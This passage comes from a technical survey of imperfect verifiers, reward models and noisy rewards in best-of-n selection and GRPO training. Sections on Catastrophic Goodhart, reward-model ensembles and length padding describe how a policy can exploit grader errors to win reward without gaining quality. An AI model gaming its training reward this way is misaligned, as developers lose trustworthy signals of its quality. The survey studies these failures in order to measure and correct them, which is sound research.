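The ceiling depends on the ratio (1 − FNR)/FPR, which is 18 here, and Youden's J can be a poor guide to it. This verifier has a J of 0.85. A verifier that rejected half of the correct answers but accepted only 1% of the wrong ones would have a J of 0.49, yet 85% of the answers it accepted would be correct. It would need about 17 draws per accepted answer instead of seven. The ceiling also falls on harder questions. With the original verifier, it is 95% if half of the model's answers are correct and 15% if one in 100 is. If the model can never solve a question, resampling eventually returns a wrong answer.

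*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), an early study of this ceiling, used the ordinary tests of two coding benchmarks as the verifier and much larger test sets as the standard for correctness. The weaker a model was, the more often its passing programs were wrong. Some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the study also penalized each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero, because the tasks that need many attempts are the ones where a passing program is most likely to be wrong.

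Weaker models are at a disadvantage partly because they write more wrong programs, which gives the tests more chances to accept one. But Iyengar found on three coding benchmarks that the FPR, the share of wrong programs the tests accept, is higher for stronger models. A developer who upgrades the model therefore needs to measure the verifier's FPR again.

Many graders return a score, and the developer decides how high it must be to pass. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed such graders using the ROC curve, which plots the share of good answers accepted against the FPR for every possible threshold. They proved that for a given question, this curve and the model's initial accuracy completely determine the results of resampling and of best-of-*n*. As the budget grows, both methods approach the same limit, given by the formula above with the ratio (1 − FNR)/FPR measured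 at the strictest thresholds. For a typical curve, resampling reaches a given accuracy with fewer draws on average than best-of-*n*.

Accuracy depends on the whole curve when there are only two answers to choose from, but only on the strictest end when there are thousands. Results with a few answers therefore can't predict results with many. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a small and a large Qwen3 grader were equally good at choosing among a few answers, but their performance differed as the number of answers grew. Dorner and colleagues proved that results up to any fixed number of answers are compatible with an eventual accuracy close to 0% or 100%.

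Asking the judge again can lower the ceiling. Suppose a judge accepts each correct answer 90% of the time. It always rejects nine-tenths of the wrong answers, but accepts the convincing other tenth 60% of the time. If 10% of answers are correct, a single verdict gives a ceiling of 62.5%. A majority vote over many verdicts accepts every correct answer but also every convincing wrong one, so the ceiling falls to 53%. Iyengar showed that this happens whenever voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but not on GPQA's science questions. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

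Iyengar proposes measuring these error rates on a small labelled pilot, then calculating how to divide the budget between more answers, other models and more checks. The resulting plans came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tested lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

### Light and heavy tails

A pass-or-fail grade can be wrong by only one step, but a reward model's score has no fixed maximum, so the effect of hard selection depends on how common extreme errors are. Errors are light-tailed if the chance of one exceeding a given size shrinks at least exponentially as that size grows, as in the normal distribution. They are heavy-tailed if that chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as with returns on financial assets.

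*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a developer who keeps only answers that score above a threshold, then raises the threshold without limit. If the scoring error is independent of quality and its tail is light enough, the true quality of the surviving answers also rises without limit, provided quality has no maximum. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality is not, true quality eventually falls back to the average it would have without selection.

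The table shows why. True quality is normally distributed with variance 1, and the independent error has variance 3 in both columns. The heavy-tailed error follows Student's *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Observed score | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

If errors are normally distributed, an answer that scores 20 most likely has both unusually high quality and an unusually large error, whereas heavy-tailed errors make it far more likely to be an ordinary answer with an enormous error.

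Developers often hope that a KL penalty will prevent such failures in training. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average reward at almost no KL divergence, and with no gain in quality, by very occasionally producing answers with enormous errors. With the *t*-distribution above, giving one answer in 1,000 an error above 1,000 raises the average reward by more than 1, at a KL divergence of about 0.013. Giving one answer in a million an error above a million also raises it by more than 1, at a divergence of about 0.00003. With a normal error of the same variance, raising the average reward by 1 requires a divergence of at least 0.17.

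The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will usually find them. They found little sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they examined. The scores that Starling 7B gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama model looked roughly normally distributed. A search for token sequences with extreme rewards found only sequences with modest rewards, which the Llama model would almost never write. Using the best of these sequences 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and later reward models may have different errors.

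Even when errors are light-tailed, selection can fail to keep raising quality if the error depends on quality. In a counterexample from the same paper, quality is normal with a variance of 1. Answers with a quality between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and all other answers get no error. The grader is therefore unbiased at every level of quality, and no error is heavy-tailed. Yet an answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of 0.87, while one that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 0.29. Excellent answers are so rare that most very high scores belong to ordinary answers with large errors. As the score threshold rises, expected quality approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because the better answers in the noisy range need smaller errors to pass. They are still right that selection can't raise expected quality without limit, as it could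 if the errors were independent of quality.

### When true quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues had already observed a decline in 2022. Human labels were too expensive for their experiment, so they treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the true scores. They used the gold model to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then used the smaller models' scores to select answers with best-of-*n* or to train a model with reinforcement learning. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell.

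For best-of-*n*, they fitted the gain in gold score with the curve

gain = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and then declines. The researchers chose this curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, where *d* is 2.4, and it predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000, where *d* is 3.2. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores and a weaker decline. A KL penalty in reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping earlier, and did not give a higher gold score at the same *d*.

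The errors behind this decline came from what the smaller models had learned. Mislabelled comparisons can't explain it, since the gold model always marked the answer it scored higher as the better one. Independent normal errors can't either, because under the shrinkage formula expected quality always rises with the observed score. Gao and colleagues suggest that selection pushed the answers outside the range of the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that range, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Kwa and colleagues likewise think dependence between error and quality is the most likely cause, though they can't rule out heavy tails in OpenAI's reward models.

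Dorner and colleagues later proved that when answers are either right or wrong, best-of-*n* can get worse with more answers only if the ROC curve is not concave, meaning that in some range of scores, a higher score makes an answer less likely to be right. They saw no decline in overall accuracy on GSM8K or MATH500.

A reward model's ordinary accuracy doesn't show how it will behave under selection. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models with different shares of flipped labels and treated each in turn as the true standard for the other nine. Accuracy correlated with the quality achieved by best-of-*n* (0.75) and by reinforcement learning (0.64), but reward models with nearly the same accuracy could lead to quite different results.

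### Rescoring and shrinking the winner

The simplest remedy is to score the winner again on data not used in the selection. In the opening example, a second score with a new, independent error would average 1.77, the winner's true quality. The new score is unbiased but can still be far off. Hu and Tang rescored the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions, which removed the average bias in the reported gain but left individual estimates off by about 6 points. Rescoring also doesn't remove systematic errors, such as a gap in a set of tests, because they don't change with the new data.

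Shrinkage needs no second test if the two variances are known. For a candidate with a score of 3.55, the formula above gives an estimate of 1.77. Hu and Tang estimated the variances from the loop's own results. With 16 questions, the winners' measured advantage over the other rewrites was 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinkage reduced this error to 0.6 points. Estimates from single runs were much less reliable.

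Xu and colleagues tested their correction by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73 across the 14 benchmarks. Their method treats the tasks as independent random draws but doesn't assume normally distributed errors.

Shrinkage depends on an assumption about how much the candidates' true quality varies. In the example, if the variance in true quality were 0.25 instead of 1, the right *k* would be 0.2 instead of 0.5. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on online experiments at Meta, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that estimates may be especially sensitive to this assumption after selection. Their method reduces this sensitivity by giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor.

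An estimate can become more accurate without improving the choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that a decision-maker who wants the best outcome needs only to pick the right option, however wrong its estimate is. In the opening example, the winner's score is 1.77 too high, but the developer loses only 0.74 by choosing it over the best answer, and neither rescoring nor shrinking the winner recovers any of that loss. Shrinkage leaves the order unchanged if every candidate has the same error variance, but it can change the order if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a score of 3 with an error variance of 3 shrinks to 0.75, while a score of 2 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.

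Scoring all 100 answers twice and choosing the highest average would raise the winner's true quality from 1.77 to 2.05, but would leave no unused score to check it. In a related trade-off, Hu and Tang's loop chose a rewrite of the instructions using half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. Neither this rule nor one based on shrinkage led to better final instructions than keeping whichever version scored higher.

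### Averaging several reward models

A developer can also combine several reward models, in the hope that an answer which fools one won't fool the others. Pessimistic scoring goes further and subtracts a multiple of their spread:

score = mean − λ × standard deviation

If four reward models score an answer 12, 4, 4 and 4, the mean is high only because of one model, and the penalty lowers the answer's score.

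Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that averaging the scores of several reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. Averaging worked better when the reward models started from separately pretrained models than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even with separate pretraining, the policy could exploit errors that all the reward models shared.

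Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why by splitting each reward model's error into a shared part *c* and an individual part *u*. With *J* reward models, the error in the mean has a variance of

Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*

Adding models shrinks only the second term. The models' disagreement depends only on *u*, so it can't be used to estimate *c*. The scores alone can't reveal the shared error, because they would be the same if the answers really were that much better. Finding it requires an outside standard, such as an answer key.

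Pessimistic scoring can therefore select a worse answer than the plain mean would. Suppose a padded answer is worth 4, but all four reward models overvalue length and score it 7.1, 7.0, 6.9 and 7.0. A better answer, worth 7.5, gets 9.5, 5.5, 8.5 and 6.5. The better answer has the higher mean, 7.5 against 7.0. With λ set to 1, the padded answer scores higher, 6.9 against 5.9, because the reward models agree more closely about it.

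When Afrin and Shihab measured the errors of four real reward models against a separate one, the average of the four was only as good as about 1.5 independent models. That implies a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, at which even an unlimited number of models would be only as good as 1.8 independent ones. In the opening example, the best of 100 answers would be worth 1.94 with four such models and 2.01 with an unlimited number, compared with 1.77 with one model and 2.24 with four independent ones. The true figure may be somewhat higher than 1.5, because any error in the separate reward model looks like an error that the other four share.

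Another test used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Choosing by the plain mean of their scores gave a correct answer on 10.0% of the problems, and pessimistic scoring gave one on 10.8%, a difference of one problem. A perfect grader would have found a correct answer on 37%. Averaging all five beat using a single reward model by 2.8 percentage points on average. However, the small model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so this was a hard test for any grader.

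### Why splitting the data can fail

Rescoring on new data works when the new score is unbiased. For example, the share of correct answers on new questions is unbiased if the answer key is right. Rescoring can fail when the new score comes from a model's predictions. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined a common procedure in which analysts fit a model to half of their data and use it to choose a policy. They then fit a second model to the other half to estimate the policy's benefit. If both models have the wrong form, they make the same mistakes, so the second estimate repeats the errors that made the policy look good in the first.

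In the simplest example, an analyst chooses a dose between 0 and 1. Suppose the benefit rises in a straight line to 10 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. The analyst assumes the benefit is proportional to the dose. The best-fitting line predicts a benefit of 9.95 at a dose of 1, so the analyst chooses that dose and gets no benefit. The line looks accurate because its typical error over the whole range is only about 0.6. With plenty of data, fitting a line to the other half of the data gives the same line and therefore the same wrong prediction.

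Models of the right form can fail too, because flexible models need regularization, which pulls their estimates towards simpler patterns where data are scarce. Selection can exploit the resulting biases. Bastani and colleagues simulated assigning refugees to cities when no assignment could raise employment above the level from random placement. The standard methods still estimated gains of about 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% that published studies had estimated from real data.

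The same thing can happen to a developer who picks answers with one reward model and measures the improvement with another, trained on new comparisons from similar raters. If both models reward length, the second will show a gain that isn't there. Bastani and colleagues recommend estimating from real outcomes instead of predicted ones. For best-of-*n*, people or a reliable test would grade a random sample of the selected answers, since a calibration set of ordinary answers would contain few of the rare errors that selection picks out.

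## Training on pass-or-fail rewards that are wrong at random

Best-of-*n* selection does not change the model, but in reinforcement learning a wrong score does, so it affects every later batch of answers. Researchers understand this process best when the verifier errs at random, with the same false positive and false negative rates for every question. Few real verifiers are this simple, but the random case gives a baseline for how much error training can tolerate and how much of the lost performance a correction can recover.

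### One step of GRPO

GRPO reinforces answers that score above the average for their group, which often has eight or sixteen answers. With a verifier, each score is 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The sign and size of the advantage determine how the model changes.

If two of eight answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing answer has −0.58. If only one of the eight passes, its advantage is +2.65, so a rare success has a strong influence. If all eight pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

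Most versions also clip the update, which removes the incentive to change an answer's probability by more than a set proportion in one step. Many add a KL penalty.

### Why the result depends on *J*

Let θ be the share of the model's answers to a question that are good. As with the judged rate earlier, the verifier passes a share *p* = FPR + *J*θ of all the answers, and the standard deviation of the scores is *s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

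A good answer has an average score of 1 − FNR, and a bad one has an average score of FPR. The difference is 1 − FNR − FPR, which is *J*. Subtracting the group mean lowers both averages equally, so the difference stays at *J*. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives

expected advantage of a good answer − expected advantage of a bad answer = *J*/*s*

Rad and colleagues derived this result, which holds when the group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be close to their expected values. The table shows it for a verifier with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, so *J* is 0.7.

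| Good answers | Gap, perfect verifier | Gap, noisy verifier | Share of the gap that remains |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 10.05 | 2.26 | 23% |
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.86 | 56% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.58 | 47% |

The same error rates do the most damage on questions that the model nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right. With a perfect verifier, scores on these questions barely vary, so dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the gap between right and wrong answers. Random errors make the scores vary more, which removes most of this effect.

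In the simplest version of their model, with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad answer, Rad and colleagues showed that the share of good answers changes at the rate

dθ/d*t* = η(*J*/*s*)θ²(1 − θ)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the direction. If *J* is positive, θ rises towards 100%. If *J* is zero, θ only drifts by chance, and if *J* is negative, θ falls towards zero. Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as *J* is positive, noise changes the rate of learning but not its "fate". A question that the model never answers correctly is an exception, because θ then stays at zero even with a perfect verifier.

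Their rule of thumb is that training takes about twice as many steps when *J* is 0.5. Late in training, false negatives can cause a much longer delay. With no false negatives, the share of bad answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*², so cutting it tenfold takes about 3.2 times as many steps. With any false negatives, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/*t*, so the same cut takes ten times as many steps.

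### A test on programming tasks

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the unit test results as the true scores and flipped them at random to produce the chosen error rates. Training used groups of eight answers and no KL penalty. After 1,410 steps, they measured what share of 594 other problems the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs. The model solved about 12.8% before training.

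| *J* | FPR | FNR | Problems solved |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The model improved when *J* was positive, hardly changed when it was zero, and lost nearly all its ability surprisingly fast when it was only −0.1. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer answers that hit the length limit. Such answers automatically scored zero, which could have lowered the effective *J*.

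The test supports the claim about the direction of learning better than the claim that noisy runs eventually catch up with clean ones. All the noisy runs ended below the clean one, and Rad and colleagues acknowledge that 1,410 steps were too few to show whether those runs would have caught up.

At a *J* of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The formula for the gap may explain this. When 12.8% of answers are good, the gap is 1.56 with only false negatives but 0.68 with only false positives, because a verifier that passes most bad answers adds a lot of variation to the scores. On questions that the model usually gets right, false negatives shrink the gap more at the same *J*. False positives may therefore be worse only for models that still fail most of their training questions.

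### What a KL penalty changes

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves that noise lowers the accuracy at which training settles. This seems to contradict "rate, not fate", but the proof assumes a KL penalty of fixed strength β, whereas the result that accuracy approaches 100% assumes no penalty.

They treat training as a series of rounds. Each round finds the policy with the highest average advantage after subtracting β times its KL divergence from the starting model. By the formula that underlies DPO, the odds of a good answer are then

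new odds = starting odds × exp(*J*/(β*s*))

Because *s* depends on the current accuracy, each round gives a slightly different result until the accuracy settles. Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers are good and β is 1, which is a strong penalty. The accuracy then settles at about 68% with a perfect verifier, and at about 50% with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2. It stops changing when the reward's pull towards good answers balances the penalty's pull towards the starting model.

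Rad and colleagues found the same kind of balance when they added a KL penalty to their equations. Random noise slows learning, and with a fixed penalty it also lowers the final accuracy. The penalty helps if *J* is negative, because accuracy then settles below its starting value instead of falling to zero.

Noise shrinks the gap but leaves the penalty unchanged, so a developer could compensate by weakening the penalty. In the example, lowering β from 1 to 0.66 brings the noisy equilibrium back to 68%. But a weaker penalty also lets the policy move further from the starting model, where it may find answers that exploit the grader.

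In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, the losses from random flips ranged from almost nothing to 31 points. With an FPR of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.4, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, while Qwen3-4B lost 27. *J* was 0.3 in both cases, so it doesn't predict the size of the loss on its own.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points to other features of these experiments that may have increased the losses. Training lasted for a fixed number of passes through the data, so slower learning would look like lower final accuracy. The main runs also left out clipping, and restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points.

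### Whether more computation closes the gap

If noise only slows learning, extra computation should make up for it. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K with random errors added to the scores. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The study added computation by having the models write more answers to each question, but the accuracy gap between noisy and clean training persisted, and each increase helped less than the one before.

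This is useful evidence about larger groups, but a weak test of the theory. A larger group gives a more precise estimate of the average update, but that average is still smaller than the clean one by the same factor. Rad and colleagues predict that the gap will close with more training steps, not larger groups.

The study also found that false negatives did more harm than false positives, the opposite of the result on programming tasks. The difficulty of the questions may explain the difference. Rad's model solved about a fifth of its problems even after clean training, whereas El Mansouri and colleagues' smallest models scored 66% to 78% on GSM8K. The formula for the gap predicts that false negatives will do more harm on questions that a model usually gets right.

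### Errors that affect a whole group

The errors discussed so far affect each answer's score independently, but errors can also affect all the answers to a question together. Gupta and Joshi report one study in which a checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 among eight answers to the same question, although the difficulty of the questions may explain part of this.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied an extreme case in which an error reverses every result in a group. Each score *r* becomes 1 − *r*. This leaves the standard deviation unchanged and reverses the sign of every advantage. If it happens with probability *e*, the expected advantage is

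(1 − *e*) × clean advantage − *e* × clean advantage = (1 − 2*e*) × clean advantage

Before clipping, the expected update therefore shrinks to 1 − 2*e* times the update from correct rewards. At a flip rate of 10%, it is 80% as large, regardless of the question's difficulty.

Flipping the scores of single answers at the same rate gives the same *J*, 0.8, but a different update, because the algorithm normalizes the scores after the errors have changed them. In a large group where 10% of answers are good, the flips raise the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.38, leaving 62% of the clean gap. When exactly half the answers are good, the standard deviation doesn't change and 80% of the gap remains, as with whole-group flips.

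Flipping individual results also creates updates where there should be none. Suppose all eight answers to a hard question are wrong. A perfect verifier fails them all, and reversing the whole group's results passes them all. In both cases every answer gets the same reward, so the model doesn't change. If each result flips independently with a 10% chance, at least one wrong answer passes 57% of the time. When exactly one passes, it gets an advantage of +2.65. Over many groups, these mistaken rewards fall on different wrong answers and partly cancel out, but they make each update less reliable.

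Plesner and colleagues tested both kinds of error by training Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python tasks from MBPP. Each task had three tests, and the reward was the share of tests that an answer passed. They used 16 answers per group and no KL penalty. Before training, the model averaged 49% on 90 other tasks. After clean training, it averaged 89.0% over two evaluations late in training. The table shows how whole-group flips changed that average, based on three to six runs at each rate.

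| Groups flipped | Change in score (points) | 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 15% | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 25% | −1.4 | −3.5 to +0.8 |
| 30% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |

All these intervals include zero, but also losses of 3 or 4 points. They reflect differences between training runs but not the choice of the 90 tasks, so uncertainty about other tasks is larger. At a flip rate of 40%, the loss was 8.4 points (interval 3.8 to 13.1).

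At a 30% flip rate, the expected update is only 0.4 times the clean one, so a loss of about 2 points is small. One reason may be that each training task had come up about 33 times by the final evaluation, with a new random decision each time about whether to flip its results. A wrong answer key would produce the same error every time. The reward also included a quarter-point penalty for any answer without a proper code block, which the flips did not affect. Some of the improvement under noise may therefore come from better formatting instead of better programming.

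Single flips did more harm than whole-group flips. At a flip rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B finished at 88.3% with whole-group flips, 86.3% when all the test results for a single answer flipped together, and 85.2% when each test result flipped separately, compared with 88.4% after clean training. GLM4 9B also did better with whole-group flips than with either kind of single flip. The results for single flips come from only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

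### Learning with 40% of rewards reversed

In an earlier experiment, random errors appeared to do little harm. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards on 40% of them. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors. When they reversed 50% of the rewards, which makes *J* zero, training collapsed.

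When Lv and colleagues reversed a reward, they reversed it for every answer to that question. They argued that flipping single answers would hardly count as noise, because it would slow learning without much effect on the final result. Plesner and colleagues' results suggest the opposite for GRPO. Lv and colleagues' argument may hold better for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method they used, which compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of the group's average. They also trained without a KL penalty, and in Rad's theory training tolerates noise better without one.

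The result depends heavily on the model. Llama-3.1-8B did worse even with correct rewards, and Gupta and Joshi describe its training as collapsing at a flip rate of 30%. The theory predicts only slower learning at that rate, because *J* is still 0.4.

Another experiment by Lv and colleagues shows why high accuracy under noise can be misleading. They rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for using phrases such as "First, I need to", whether or not its answer was right. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still peaked at 70.2%, before its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space for an answer. A model that can improve this much without learning which answers are correct will seem robust to errors in marking answers right or wrong.

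Some Qwen models have improved even with completely random rewards, although the theory predicts no systematic change. Gupta and Joshi report that such rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that clipping favours habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. Another is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 55% of the problems, compared with 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Results on newer problems and other model families are therefore better evidence of how well training tolerates noise.

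### Correcting the rewards

A developer who knows the error rates can replace each observed score *r* with

corrected reward = (*r* − FPR)/*J*

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula applied to a single answer. With an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, a pass becomes 0.9/0.7, or 1.286, and a fail becomes −0.1/0.7, or −0.143. A good answer passes 80% of the time, so its average corrected reward is

0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1

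A bad answer passes 10% of the time, so its average is

0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0

These are the true scores, so the corrected reward is unbiased. Its variance is 1/*J*² times that of the observed score, or about twice as large here.

In standard GRPO, however, this correction has no effect. The correction subtracts a constant from every score and divides by another constant. GRPO then subtracts the group mean, which removes the first constant, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the second. For example, if three of eight answers pass, the raw scores have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484, so a pass has an advantage of 0.625/0.484, or 1.29. The corrected scores have a mean of 0.393 and a standard deviation of 0.692, so a pass has an advantage of (1.286 − 0.393)/0.692, which is also 1.29.

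El Mansouri and colleagues solve this by dividing by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without grading errors. They start with the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part that the errors add:

*Z* = Var(corrected rewards) − [*m* FNR(1 − FNR) + (1 − *m*) FPR(1 − FPR)]/*J*²

Here *m* is the group's average corrected reward, which estimates the share of good answers. In a large group where half the answers are good, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.505. The errors account for 0.255 of this, and the remaining 0.25 is the variance of the true scores. Dividing by the square root of 0.25, which is 0.5, restores the clean gap of 2.00. Dividing by the ordinary standard deviation of the corrected rewards, 0.71, would give 1.41 again.

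*Z* is much less reliable in small groups and can be negative. With seven passes out of eight and the same error rates, it is about −0.09. The algorithm then replaces *Z* with a small positive number, but dividing by a number that is too small produces an enormous update.

The other option is Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The expected gap is then *J* without the correction and 1 with it, as in clean training. But because El Mansouri and colleagues use the same two error rates for every question, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/*J*. This has the same effect as a higher learning rate combined with a weaker KL penalty. Common optimizers such as Adam largely cancel a constant change in the size of updates, so the weaker penalty probably matters most. A developer might get much the same benefit by tuning the penalty,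 without estimating error rates.

With standard GRPO, the variance adjustment also restores the balance between questions. Random errors upset that balance by shrinking the update by different amounts on different questions, as the first table shows.

### Measuring the error rates

To estimate a real reward model's false positive and false negative rates, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of GSM8K's training data, or about 1,494 examples. They kept half of the correct answers and made the other half wrong by changing numbers in them. They measured the false positive rate on the altered answers and the false negative rate on the unaltered ones. For reward models that give continuous scores, they first chose a threshold for passing.

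They proved that the estimate of *J* will be within a proportion δ of its true value, with a probability of at least 1 − α, if the number of good answers and the number of bad answers are each at least

(2/(δ²*J*²)) ln(4/α)

With 747 of each, this guarantees with 95% confidence that the estimate is within 23.5% of the true value for a reward model with a *J* of 0.46, and within 18.4% for one with a *J* of 0.59. The guarantee is cautious, since the usual standard errors give narrower 95% intervals of about ±10% and ±6%. Because the formula squares *J*, a developer needs four times as many examples for the same relative precision if *J* is half as large.

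A larger sample won't help if the examples are unlike the answers the model writes in training. An altered number may be easier to detect than a plausible mistake in reasoning. One reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2% of the altered answers, but its FPR on a policy's natural mistakes could be much higher. The rates can also change during training, but the method measures them only once, at the start.

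### How much the correction helps

The table shows accuracy after training with Dr. GRPO and real reward models. APPS is a set of programming problems.

| Task | Trained model | Reward model's FPR | Reward model's FNR | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.22 | 0.32 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.02 | 0.39 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.22 | 0.32 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
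| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.02 | 0.39 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| APPS | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.53 | 0.23 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| APPS | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.53 | 0.23 | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The correction helped in all six cases, by 0.1 to 6.7 points. It also helped in every test with simulated errors, but usually recovered only part of the lost accuracy. With an FPR of 0.4 and an FNR of 0.5, it raised Qwen3-0.6B from 48.4% to 56.3% on GSM8K, compared with 74.3% in clean training. *J* is only 0.1 at those error rates, so the corrected rewards have 100 times the variance of the observed scores.

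The results with standard GRPO give a rough idea of how much accuracy varies by chance. In one comparison, El Mansouri and colleagues corrected the rewards but still divided by the ordinary standard deviation. The division cancels the correction, so this should be the same method as no correction. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K.

| Source of rewards | No correction | Corrected rewards only | Corrected rewards and variance |
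|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulated errors (FPR 0.2, FNR 0.1) | 75.7% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

El Mansouri and colleagues interpret the drop from 76.5% to 72.8% as evidence that correcting only the rewards does harm. But the two methods are identical by their own algebra, so the difference must come from chance or some detail of the software. Two equivalent methods can therefore differ by almost 4 points, more than the full correction gained in any of the three rows. The evidence for the correction is that it helped consistently, and a developer shouldn't expect a particular gain of 2 or 3 points to recur.

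With simulated errors at a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% accuracy with the correction, more than 5 points above its accuracy in clean training. This result also looks too good. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may act as regularization. Chance and the weaker effective KL penalty are simpler explanations, because there is no obvious reason why a method designed to reproduce clean training would beat it.

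### Correcting with only the false-negative rate

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the formula above a backward correction. It also proposes a forward correction, which needs only the FNR. The forward correction suits the rule-based checkers common in mathematics, which rarely accept a wrong answer but may reject a right one written in an unexpected form, such as 12/36 instead of 1/3.

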